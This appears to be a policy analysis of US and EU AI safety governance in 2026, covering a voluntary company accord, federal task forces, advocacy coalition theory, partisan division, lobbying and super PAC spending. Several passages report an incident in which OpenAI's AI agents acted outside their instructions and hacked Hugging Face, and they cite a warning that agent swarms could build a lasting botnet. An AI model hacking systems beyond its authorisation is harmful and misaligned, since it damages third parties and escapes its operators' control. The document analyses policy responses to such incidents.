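On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to Cybernews, it will also review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult public interest groups and religious organisations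 as well as companies. This gives campaign groups a formal way to contribute, though consultation is much weaker access than the companies had when they signed the accord.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's main aims as protecting American technology and preventing misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The July incident, by contrast, involved AI agents that acted outside their instructions.

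Officials and the companies set the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but missing one is not illegal.

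The table compares what different advocates had asked for with what the federal executive had done by early December.

| Request | Who made it | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory independent evaluation | Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies; Anthropic | Voluntary audits, with no rules for choosing auditors |
| Incident reports to an agency within 15 days | Anthropic | A review of the government's current reporting mechanisms |
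| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei | Outside auditors or evaluators, but no common standard of access |
| International work on tools for pacing AI | Company employees | An incident channel and dialogue with China |
| A halt to frontier development | PauseAI | None |

The executive acted most fully on requests that companies could meet without giving up control over what they build. The requests and the accord both include outside evaluation, but the accord does not make it a legal duty or set rules for choosing evaluators. Those provisions would make outside evaluation much harder to evade.

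In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called for laws in addition to the accord. They would cover risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and the pace of development. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Zvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's efforts to lead on safety also encourage its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards remain badly inadequate.

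### Were the incidents focusing events?

The July incident meets only some of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event. It was sudden and highly unusual, but Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. An event can also qualify by revealing the possibility of greater harm. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a company with a stake in the debate, although few people are better placed to make such a forecast.

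Birkland also expects officials and the public to learn about an event at practically the same time. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The delay was short in this case, but Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July went back to April. Unlike an earthquake, an AI incident may stay unknown to outsiders until a company finds it and decides to publish it. Unless reporting is compulsory, companies can influence which incidents become focusing events.

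It is also uncertain how much attention the incident itself produced. House Democrats were already discussing AI the week before OpenAI's disclosure, mainly in connection with the economy and data centres, and safety became much more prominent afterwards. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that safety concerns became mainstream after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and publicly warned of the dangers. He gives the break-ins as a separate reason why Amodei's essay found a receptive audience.

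In the ten weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the accord, the employees' letter, further disclosures, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all drew attention to AI safety. A simple comparison of July with October therefore cannot separate their effects from those of the break-in.

To see which events mattered, researchers could count the congressional statements on AI that mention loss of control each week, with separate counts for jobs, data centres and competition with China. For example, if loss of control appeared in 2% of statements on AI in early July, 6% in August and 15% in late September, 9 of the 13 percentage points of increase would have come after August. There seems to be no published count of this kind for summer 2026.

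Other governments responded differently to the same incident. British ministers declined to support a ban on superintelligence and said they were considering narrower measures. A government's politics, laws and relations with AI companies can affect its response, so the incident alone cannot explain why the United States chose a voluntary accord.

### What explains the government's response?

One possible explanation is that earlier advocacy influenced the accord. Advocates had demanded outside evaluation for years, and METR and similar groups had shown that it was feasible. Company employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei's essay appeared 17 days before the accord. He later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own. But the timing is weak evidence of influence, especially since the accord also resembles Biden's commitments and corporate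 law, which are other possible sources.

There is more direct evidence that events mattered. In early 2025 the administration showed little interest in AI safety, but in September 2026 it signed an accord with a clause against unauthorised hacking by models. It is hard to imagine that clause without the break-ins. However, the break-ins do not explain the board committees, or why companies rather than the government would choose the auditors.

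A third explanation is that the administration chose voluntary measures to avoid binding ones. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House plan that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. This description is a machine-generated summary that no editor had reviewed. AGORA collected the document on 1 July, before the incident. Trump also rejected Amodei's call to slow down.

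Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a decision to continue self-regulation. The administration therefore preferred voluntary measures before the incident, and the incident seems not to have changed that preference.

There are also innocent reasons to start with a voluntary agreement. A president cannot pass a law alone, and Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that legislation takes time, so companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its safeguards into law.

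The companies may have had political reasons to sign. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Novak expected them to investigate companies that had worked closely with Trump (*DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*). A voluntary accord could help companies argue that new laws were unnecessary, but not all the signatories were using it that way, since Amodei continued to support legislation.

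The three explanations are compatible because each explains a different part of the response. The incidents are probably the best explanation for why the administration acted in 2026, and its existing opposition to regulation explains why it chose a voluntary accord. Advocates' most plausible contribution was to the demand for outside evaluation. The role of company leaders and employees in that demand is easier to identify than that of campaign groups, which had no visible part in the signing and whose more ambitious demands the administration did not adopt.

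The Super Intelligence Force's report could help show whether the administration meant the accord as a first step toward regulation or as a way to avoid binding rules. The second explanation will seem less likely if the report recommends compulsory outside audits, and much more likely if officials cite the accord as a reason to oppose auditing bills in the new Congress.

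## Advocacy coalitions and party division

The July incident did not turn the Trump administration against voluntary rules. The advocacy coalition framework, which political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, offers a general explanation for such results. In their view, rival groups of allies compete over policy for years, and an accident changes policy only if one group manages to use it.

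### Beliefs and resources

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith assume that specialists make most policy within a policy subsystem, meaning the people who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory, such as water in California. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible include researchers, journalists and some judges as well as legislators, officials and interest groups. A mature subsystem, unlike a nascent one, has participants who have long worked on the subject, and agencies and organisations with units devoted to it.

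People in a subsystem hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as how far governments should interfere with markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply those convictions to the whole subsystem. In AI policy, these would include beliefs about whether loss of control is a serious danger and whether governments or companies should manage it. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as whether a reporting duty should begin at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations. New evidence can change secondary beliefs fairly easily, but it seldom changes policy core beliefs.

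An advocacy coalition consists of actors from different organisations who share policy core beliefs and coordinate over years. Sabatier and Weible expect two to five coalitions in a typical subsystem, with one usually dominant. Members may coordinate only weakly, by watching what their allies do and choosing a complementary strategy. Conflict helps keep coalitions together through the "devil shift", in which people see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are.

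Coalitions draw on six resources: allies with legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money and skilful leaders. By autumn 2026, AI safety advocates had plenty of information and widespread public concern, but few committed legislators and few people willing to protest. This mix leaves a coalition better placed to get a hearing than to get a law passed.

### Why a shock is not enough

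In the original framework, major policy change required a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government. Sabatier and Weible's example is the Iranian revolution of 1979, which affected American rules on car pollution through oil supplies and the election of Ronald Reagan. They later added internal shocks, such as an oil spill caused by the petroleum industry. An internal shock is more awkward for the dominant coalition because it casts doubt on that coalition's own policies.

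Both kinds of shock redistribute resources, for instance by attracting donors, changing public opinion or giving a different committee a reason to act. To change policy, someone then has to use those resources while the dominant coalition tries to keep its position. Nohrstedt notes in *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research* that research on crises commonly attributes policy change to such strategic mobilisation.

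AI policy has had both external and internal shocks. Trump's election in 2024 was external, and through it safety advocates lost allies who had legal authority. The July 2026 incident was internal because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so it should have strengthened the critics' beliefs and created doubt among defenders of voluntary rules. There was some doubt within the companies, but the incident did not convert Amodei, who had already called for binding rules in June. The officials with authority over federal policy still preferred voluntary measures.

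The other two paths to change do not need a shock. In policy-oriented learning, experience or new information gradually changes beliefs, mostly secondary ones, over ten years or more. In a negotiated agreement, rival coalitions settle after reaching a "hurting stalemate", which none of them is willing to let continue. They also need time to build trust, and much of their dispute must be about facts that research can help settle.

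A federal law that combined compulsory audits with limited preemption of state laws might be a compromise between AI companies and safety advocates. Companies dislike following different rules in each state, and advocates dislike relying on companies' promises. However, a company that can keep training models under voluntary rules may not dislike the present situation enough to bargain.

Part of the disagreement is also about values. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) describes about a dozen meetings with AI safety advocates, whom he regards as a new interest group in Washington. He doubts their predictions of catastrophe and objects that many overlook constitutional limits on regulation. Better forecasting and legal research could narrow both disputes. But he also argues that if advanced AI reduces mortality, society should accept even large existential risks. Someone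 who holds that view could accept safety researchers' risk estimates and still oppose the laws they propose.

### How many AI coalitions are there?

A study by Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025), presented at a conference in Bologna, applies the framework to American AI policy under President Biden. It identifies a libertarian coalition of "innovation regulationists," who wanted minimal regulation, and a coalition of "ethical regulationists," who wanted stricter controls. The study concludes that the innovation regulationists influenced policy effectively and that this helps explain why binding rules remained limited.

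The published summary does not mention catastrophic risk. The framework groups people by their policy core beliefs, which include how serious a problem is and what causes it, so wanting stricter controls is not enough to place PauseAI among the ethical regulationists. A civil rights lawyer who considers biased hiring software the main danger from AI may share few of these beliefs with someone who fears extinction. The limited regulation under Biden is also weak evidence of the first coalition's influence, since Congress passes few laws on any contested subject.

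Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, similarly distinguish regulation "optimists" from "skeptics". These two categories may be enough to predict a vote on whether to regulate at all, but they are much less useful for predicting what a law would contain.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) separates the two groups that the Maastricht categories risk merging. It compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation focused on extinction risk, wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto presents technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants technology to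 serve marginalised communities and supports refusing harmful systems even when technically feasible.

One text cannot represent a whole camp. The first text, for example, does not reflect the programme of a group such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants audits rather than a halt. The comparison also leaves out unions, child-safety groups and national-security specialists, but the table includes them.

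| Group | Main concern | Typical demands | Example of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Loss of control over AI, or its use for mass harm | Anything from independent testing to a halt | Wrote to the Senate with consumer and civic groups in September 2026 |
| Ethics and civil rights groups | Discrimination, surveillance and corporate power | Bias audits and bans on certain uses | Sought EU rules on general-purpose models, as safety advocates did |
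| Unions | Job losses, monitoring and copying of workers' voices or faces | Bargaining rights, consent and human staff in some roles | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk |
| Child-safety and family groups | Harmful chatbots and sexual exploitation | Age limits, safer design and liability | Opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025, as safety groups did |
| National-security specialists | China's progress, weapons and theft of models | Export controls, security rules and testing | Shared support for chip export controls with Americans for Responsible Innovation |
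| Accelerationists | Slow growth and defeat by China | Few rules and a single national standard | Shared the White House's aim of overriding state laws |

Most of these examples show people supporting the same measure, which they could have done without speaking to each other. The joint letter to the Senate is stronger evidence of coordination because the signatories had to agree on a text, but one letter does not show that they will work together for years.

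Inferring coalitions from public statements is a general weakness of research that uses the framework, because organisations adapt what they say to their audience. A safety group may talk about China in a Republican office and about corporate power in a Democratic one, so a researcher who coded its statements could place it in two coalitions. The political scientist Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework did not adequately explain why people with similar beliefs would coordinate when each could leave the work to others. Weible later asked participants in a dispute over marine reserves in California whom they tried to coordinate with, and their answers formed clusters that matched policy core beliefs. Researchers could ask AI organisations the same question.

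Other research also gives reasons for caution about the advocacy coalition framework. The International Public Policy Association's overview (IPPA) describes mixed evidence on whether coalitions need shared core beliefs, since trust, interests and resources also bring people together. *Policy Change* (2017), a review of 148 policy processes, found that change often followed several paths at once and that researchers left many of the framework's concepts unused. *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, by Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues, examined 76 changes to oil and gas policy in Colorado. It found that some changes grew out of earlier decisions or attempts to reduce conflict, which are not among the framework's four standard paths.

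*Global governance of emerging technologies and the advocacy coalition framework* (Lo, Onderco and Polito, 2026) introduces a set of studies that apply the framework to new technologies, including military AI. But applying the framework to AI policy is also difficult because researchers are supposed to follow a subsystem for a decade or more, and most campaigns about catastrophic AI risk are younger than that. Groups that look like a coalition in 2026 may have split up by 2030.

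### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

In 2020, before proposing its AI Act, the European Commission asked organisations what worried them about AI and what the law should require. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU, about 40% of them from businesses. They averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about concerns and six about mandatory requirements, each scored from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

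| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried and wanted laxer rules, particularly in countries with strong AI industries, but even their average was well above the middle of the scale. Technology firms did not differ measurably from other businesses in the rules they wanted.

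Despite this broad support for regulation, organisations disagreed about enforcement. A migrants' rights organisation wanted outside bodies to check compliance, while a digital industry association warned against burdensome requirements. The consultation covered safety, discrimination and accuracy rather than catastrophic risks, and it came before most officials had heard of general-purpose models, which people can adapt to almost any task.

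The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI mainly by intended use, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring or border control. That summer, the Future of Life Institute argued that the law should also cover general-purpose systems, because otherwise small companies that adapted a model might carry responsibilities that only its developer could meet.

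EU governments were divided. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired their negotiations, proposed leaving general-purpose systems largely outside the AI Act. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for some of these systems, and governments adopted a version of this idea on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had come out less than a week earlier, so it cannot be why they took up the subject.

ChatGPT made the subject much more prominent, and the European Parliament adopted tougher rules in June 2023. By then, critics of the catastrophic-risk movement also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In March 2023, Gebru and her co-authors had condemned the Future of Life Institute's pause letter for distracting from present harms. Two weeks later, she was among more than 50 signatories of a brief calling for this coverage from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.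 The two sides wanted the same extension of the law but were not a coalition.

Companies resisted at several points. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to a document that *Time* later published. Tallberg and colleagues mention an open letter in which about 150 executives attacked the Parliament's position as a threat to European competitiveness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for the underlying models with codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. France had helped to introduce earlier duties but now opposed stricter ones.

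Negotiators reached a compromise that December. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

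The Act therefore kept binding duties despite resistance from three large governments. But it does not require developers to get a licence or pass an independent audit before releasing a model, and it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, although they must still comply with the Act.

The case fits a broad version of the prior-attention claim better than a narrow one. Few politicians were interested in general-purpose models when safety advocates raised them, but the EU was already writing an AI law and its institutions had to decide what it would cover. Without that law, the Future of Life Institute would have had no text to amend. It is uncertain how much the institute contributed, because some officials had noticed the same gap in coverage and ethics researchers had their own reasons to close it.

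### Broad alliances

The simplest argument for a broad alliance is that it brings more votes. Suppose that 40 senators would support independent audits of advanced models and 45 would support age limits for chatbots, with 25 senators in both groups. A bill that combined the measures could get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but only if no senator who supported one measure rejected the bill because of the other.

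AI safety advocates disagree about whether to build such alliances. In one online exchange, a supporter of joint protests said most people he had talked to wanted to use other concerns about AI as a "force multiplier on shared policy goals". Another advocate replied that harms unconnected to the problem of controlling superhuman AI seemed "more of a distraction than a help".

The second advocate did not object to compromise in principle. He said he would feel differently if there were already politically feasible policies that would greatly reduce the danger and needed only votes. He thought that only radical measures, such as an international pause, would help enough, and that politicians would adopt them only if they understood the danger accurately. An alliance that talks about many other problems might make it harder for them to understand the danger.

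The disagreement therefore depends largely on the policy. For compulsory audits, the main obstacle is probably a lack of votes, and a union or parents' group can support audits without expecting an AI takeover. For a worldwide halt, legislators won over by other concerns could withdraw their support once they saw what a halt would require them to give up. Advocates who consider audits almost useless will also judge an alliance very differently from those who consider audits a good start.

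A third participant worried about "conflationary alliances", whose members appear to agree because they use the same word for different things. "AI safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots, stopping hackers or preventing extinction, so a government can claim to have delivered it by doing only one of these.

Opponents can also split an alliance by satisfying some of its members. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to prepare a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. If Congress does this, child-safety groups would have less reason to oppose preemption, while advocates worried about catastrophic risk could lose the state laws they care about. A joint commitment to oppose broad preemption, like the one in the September letter, makes such a split harder but cannot prevent it.

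### How new issues become partisan

Broad alliances are most useful before politicians divide by party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied that early stage in US state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined debates in the Idaho, Illinois and Colorado legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy to address. Overall, 65% of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait.

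The parties differed much more over what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight or self-regulation. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more staff and expertise on AI. The parties also disagreed about particular uses of AI. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

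Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. With only around 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect a difference between the parties only if it was at least roughly 15 to 20 points. The survey is therefore stronger evidence for the larger gaps over regulation than for the apparent agreement about risk.

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a debate can trigger party loyalties: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they consider, who takes part, and which existing subject they attach the issue to. Idaho's 2019 law on software that assesses defendants before trial illustrates the first. Supporters initially said the software could be racially biased, which some legislators disputed. The Republican sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how the software reached its results.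 He dropped a requirement to show that it was free from bias but kept one for public access to its documentation, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, was an unusual supporter of the bill. These companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software might encourage. Jacobson and colleagues point out that Republicans who normally resist regulation may accept it when it protects an established industry from AI.

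Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI pitted insurance companies against civil rights and consumer groups, and it passed on party lines. In 2022, some Republicans voted for a state law restricting facial recognition in schools and law enforcement. Six academics supported that bill, and the companies that opposed it lacked united support from users of the technology. The academics may have helped, but the bill also regulated public bodies rather than private insurers, which could by itself explain the Republican votes.

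Bipartisan agreement on a weak law can also hide disagreement between the parties. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. A number of Republicans then voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a light rule to avoid a stricter one, while Democrats hoped to build on it later. Because the researchers selected only laws that passed, they could not study bills that party conflict had stopped.

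None of these laws concerned catastrophic risk. Loss of control has one advantage in Jacobson and colleagues' scheme, because neither party has a long-standing position on it. The proposed remedies are more familiar, and a new federal department with power over private companies, as in the House superintelligence bill, is the kind of tool that divides the parties whatever legislators think of the danger.

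### Republicans and Democrats in 2026

By 2026, the division in Washington over AI was only partly between the parties. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That margin exaggerates the agreement, because some of the moratorium's supporters voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But Republican governors and attorneys general had openly opposed the moratorium, and a Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, led the effort against it.

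Republicans were still divided in March 2026, when conservative family groups formed the Alliance for Better Future. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the alliance called itself "pro-innovation", wanted "common-sense" limits on AI development, and planned to fund polling and publicity. Its members included the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The alliance's chief executive accused technology companies of trying to write the rules in Washington and eliminate state protections.

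That same month, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace state rules that conflicted with the administration's policy. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*, describes the lobbying that followed, which set accelerationists against a movement focused on children. Both had conservative supporters, so party membership alone was not enough to identify which side someone was on.

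Some Republicans in Congress were also concerned about loss of control. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened the inquiry into OpenAI after the July incident, had introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 to require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation. Democrats were not united behind strict rules either. California's governor had vetoed his own party's bill on catastrophic risk.

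Still, there are signs of a wider divide. Jacobson and colleagues cite opinion research that found growing party differences over AI governance, and members on the left of Congress introduced the two bills to ban superintelligence. The Republican president rejected calls to slow development, which gives other Republicans a reason to do the same. Congress had not held a recorded vote on a major bill about catastrophic risk, so there was no direct measure of how divided its members were on it.

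Available evidence suggests that the parties differ more over binding rules and preemption than over whether AI is dangerous. That difference would still be a serious obstacle to legislation. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but they need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and many more to override a presidential veto. Safety advocates who became part of the Democratic coalition would probably get more hearings and bills, but could lose the Republican votes they need to pass a law.

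## Industry lobbying and election spending

A federal AI safety law would need votes from both parties, and AI companies and investors are courting both. These companies and investors have money, technical staff and regular contact with officials. Political scientists disagree about how often such advantages decide policy, partly because the public follows some of the issues they have studied much more closely than others.

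### Business power on quiet issues

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper 2011) examines rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care a lot about these rules because they can lose their jobs in a hostile takeover, but most voters have never thought about the rules. Culpepper found that organised managers largely got to make them. He attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

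Legislators gain few votes by mastering an obscure subject, so they tend to rely on people who already understand it, many of whom work for the companies. If voters start to care about the subject, a rival can raise it at the next election, which gives legislators a reason to seek other advice. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

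American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith, which similarly found that the US Chamber of Commerce, a top spender on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The study covered more than two thousand issues on which the Chamber took a position. However, an issue often becomes prominent because something has gone badly wrong. Companies may then lose ground because of the scandal itself, so public attention may matter less than it seems to.

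If Culpepper is right, a campaign that only raises attention can still affect policy by making it riskier for legislators to defer to companies. But voters who care about AI may not follow how a regulator defines an independent auditor. Companies could lose a public vote on whether to regulate, then win back much of what they lost when officials write the details. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that was dominated by managerial interests. The committee looked like a failure, but it left in place managers' defences against hostile takeovers, which were what managers most wanted to keep.

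Both sides can also try to change salience. FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021), which introduces a set of later studies, stresses that salience is not inherent to an issue. Campaigners therefore have reason to publicise AI policy, while companies that benefit from deference have reason to keep it technical and dull.

### Why money rarely predicts who wins

Studies of lobbying often start from a famous victory, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided this by choosing issues at random. They drew organisations from US lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, many obscure, such as Medicaid payments for clinical social workers in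 nursing homes.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They identified 214 "sides", or sets of people who wanted the same outcome whether or not they worked together. According to the publisher's summary, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. If that figure is a share of variance, the correlation between resources and success was below about 0.22.

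One reason for the weak link is that wealthy groups often faced other wealthy groups. Another is that about 40% of the 2,221 advocates were government officials, whose support lobbying budgets do not measure. The third is that existing law already reflects earlier victories. As Baumgartner said of the wealthy in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." A study of attempts to change the law therefore misses much of what money has achieved.

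Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of a group's success. In its review of the book, the Cato Institute notes that defenders often did not need to mobilise. Challengers did better with time. PPI quotes the finding that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two.

AI companies do not always have this advantage. In late 2026 no federal law required independent testing of the most advanced models, so a company that opposed such a law was defending the status quo. On preemption, safety advocates are defending the status quo, because states can regulate AI until Congress stops them. The industry needs a new law, and advocates only have to block it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state laws fits this pattern. A bargain that combined preemption with federal safety rules would require each side to give up a position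 that is easy to defend.

The study is a limited guide to 2026 because it ended before court decisions in 2010 led to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It also compares groups that could already afford to lobby. According to Good Authority, groups with few resources have to concentrate on the largest fights, while businesses can pursue many smaller issues at once. Companies could therefore lose fights over the most visible AI bills and still win more often overall.

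### Counting meetings and lobbying money

In Britain, ministers' published diaries are the clearest sign of an imbalance. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI, which had concentrated on ordinary parliamentarians. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ratio of industry to non-industry voices was 8.7 to 1, according to the same assessment.

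The published figures are not fully consistent. If industry accounted for 314 of the 350 AI meetings at DSIT, industry meetings outnumbered the other 36 by 8.7 to 1. But the same assessment gives a total of 28 for all non-industry voices, which would make the ratio 11.2 to 1.

Such counts vary with how a researcher reads the official records. In the list for January to March 2025, DSIT (2025) gave Anthropic, AMD and Microsoft separate rows for 6 January, although the stated purpose was identical. In the next quarter's list, DSIT put more than a dozen drug companies in a single row. Counting rows therefore gives a different total from counting meetings or organisations. A researcher must also decide which meetings were about AI. Nobody independent of ControlAI appears to have published a matching count, so both the 530 and the 8.7 to 1 remain unconfirmed.

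Other counts also show frequent contact between technology companies and the UK government. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had 15 meetings with seven large American technology companies in the first quarter of 2025. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 161 meetings, on all subjects, between the technology industry and ministers or senior officials in the second half of 2024. Of these, 47 were between senior officials and five large companies, and lists of ministers' meetings leave these out.

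The ratio of meetings does not measure influence over safety policy, since some meetings concern other subjects. UKTN (2025) reports that officials met Anthropic in December 2024 to discuss AI in public services, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Kyle defended his meetings as "how you deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back*. But companies that see ministers every week can also raise other matters, and they become familiar sources of advice. Published records also omit phone calls, conversations at events and most contact with ministers' political advisers.

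American lobbying records give more detail about spending than about meetings. Organisations that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent and which subjects they lobbied on. For 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, but its total includes lobbying on other subjects such as privacy and tax, and the law does not require a separate figure for AI.

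These totals also exclude advertising, research and the work of many specialists who deal with regulators but do not have to register as lobbyists. Safety groups' figures are also incomplete, because placing a fellow in a Senate office does not count as lobbying. Comparing registered spending would understate both sides' efforts to influence policy by unknown amounts.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

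AI investors put much larger sums into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants a single, light federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It copied the approach of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which supports friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against selected critics.

Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. It reported another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026 in its next filing. According to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by then, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. These four people had supplied about 99% of the money.

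The network claimed to have raised more money than its filings showed. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's announcement that it had raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of the network's finances, showed $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs in late November. The rest may have been pledges, or money held by an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors.

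Public First, the main rival network, supports stricter rules. Its parent non-profit, which does not have to name its donors either, says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026, and Amodei gave $1 million to the super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its donations in elections. This condition has limited effect if Anthropic's money pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns.

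The table gives both networks' results as reported shortly after the election in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | Policy aim | Reported spending | Congressional candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

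Citation Needed's tracker attributes only $37.3 million to Leading the Future because it counts just the money spent for or against particular federal candidates. The higher total may include state campaigns and running costs. On either measure, safety advocates were not short of election money, though their access to British ministers was limited.

Other companies focused on the states. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes committees that Meta funded in Texas and California, and another that Meta and Google backed in California's legislative races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker, found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta as of late June. The committees' size is hard to judge from spending alone, since they can hold large reserves.

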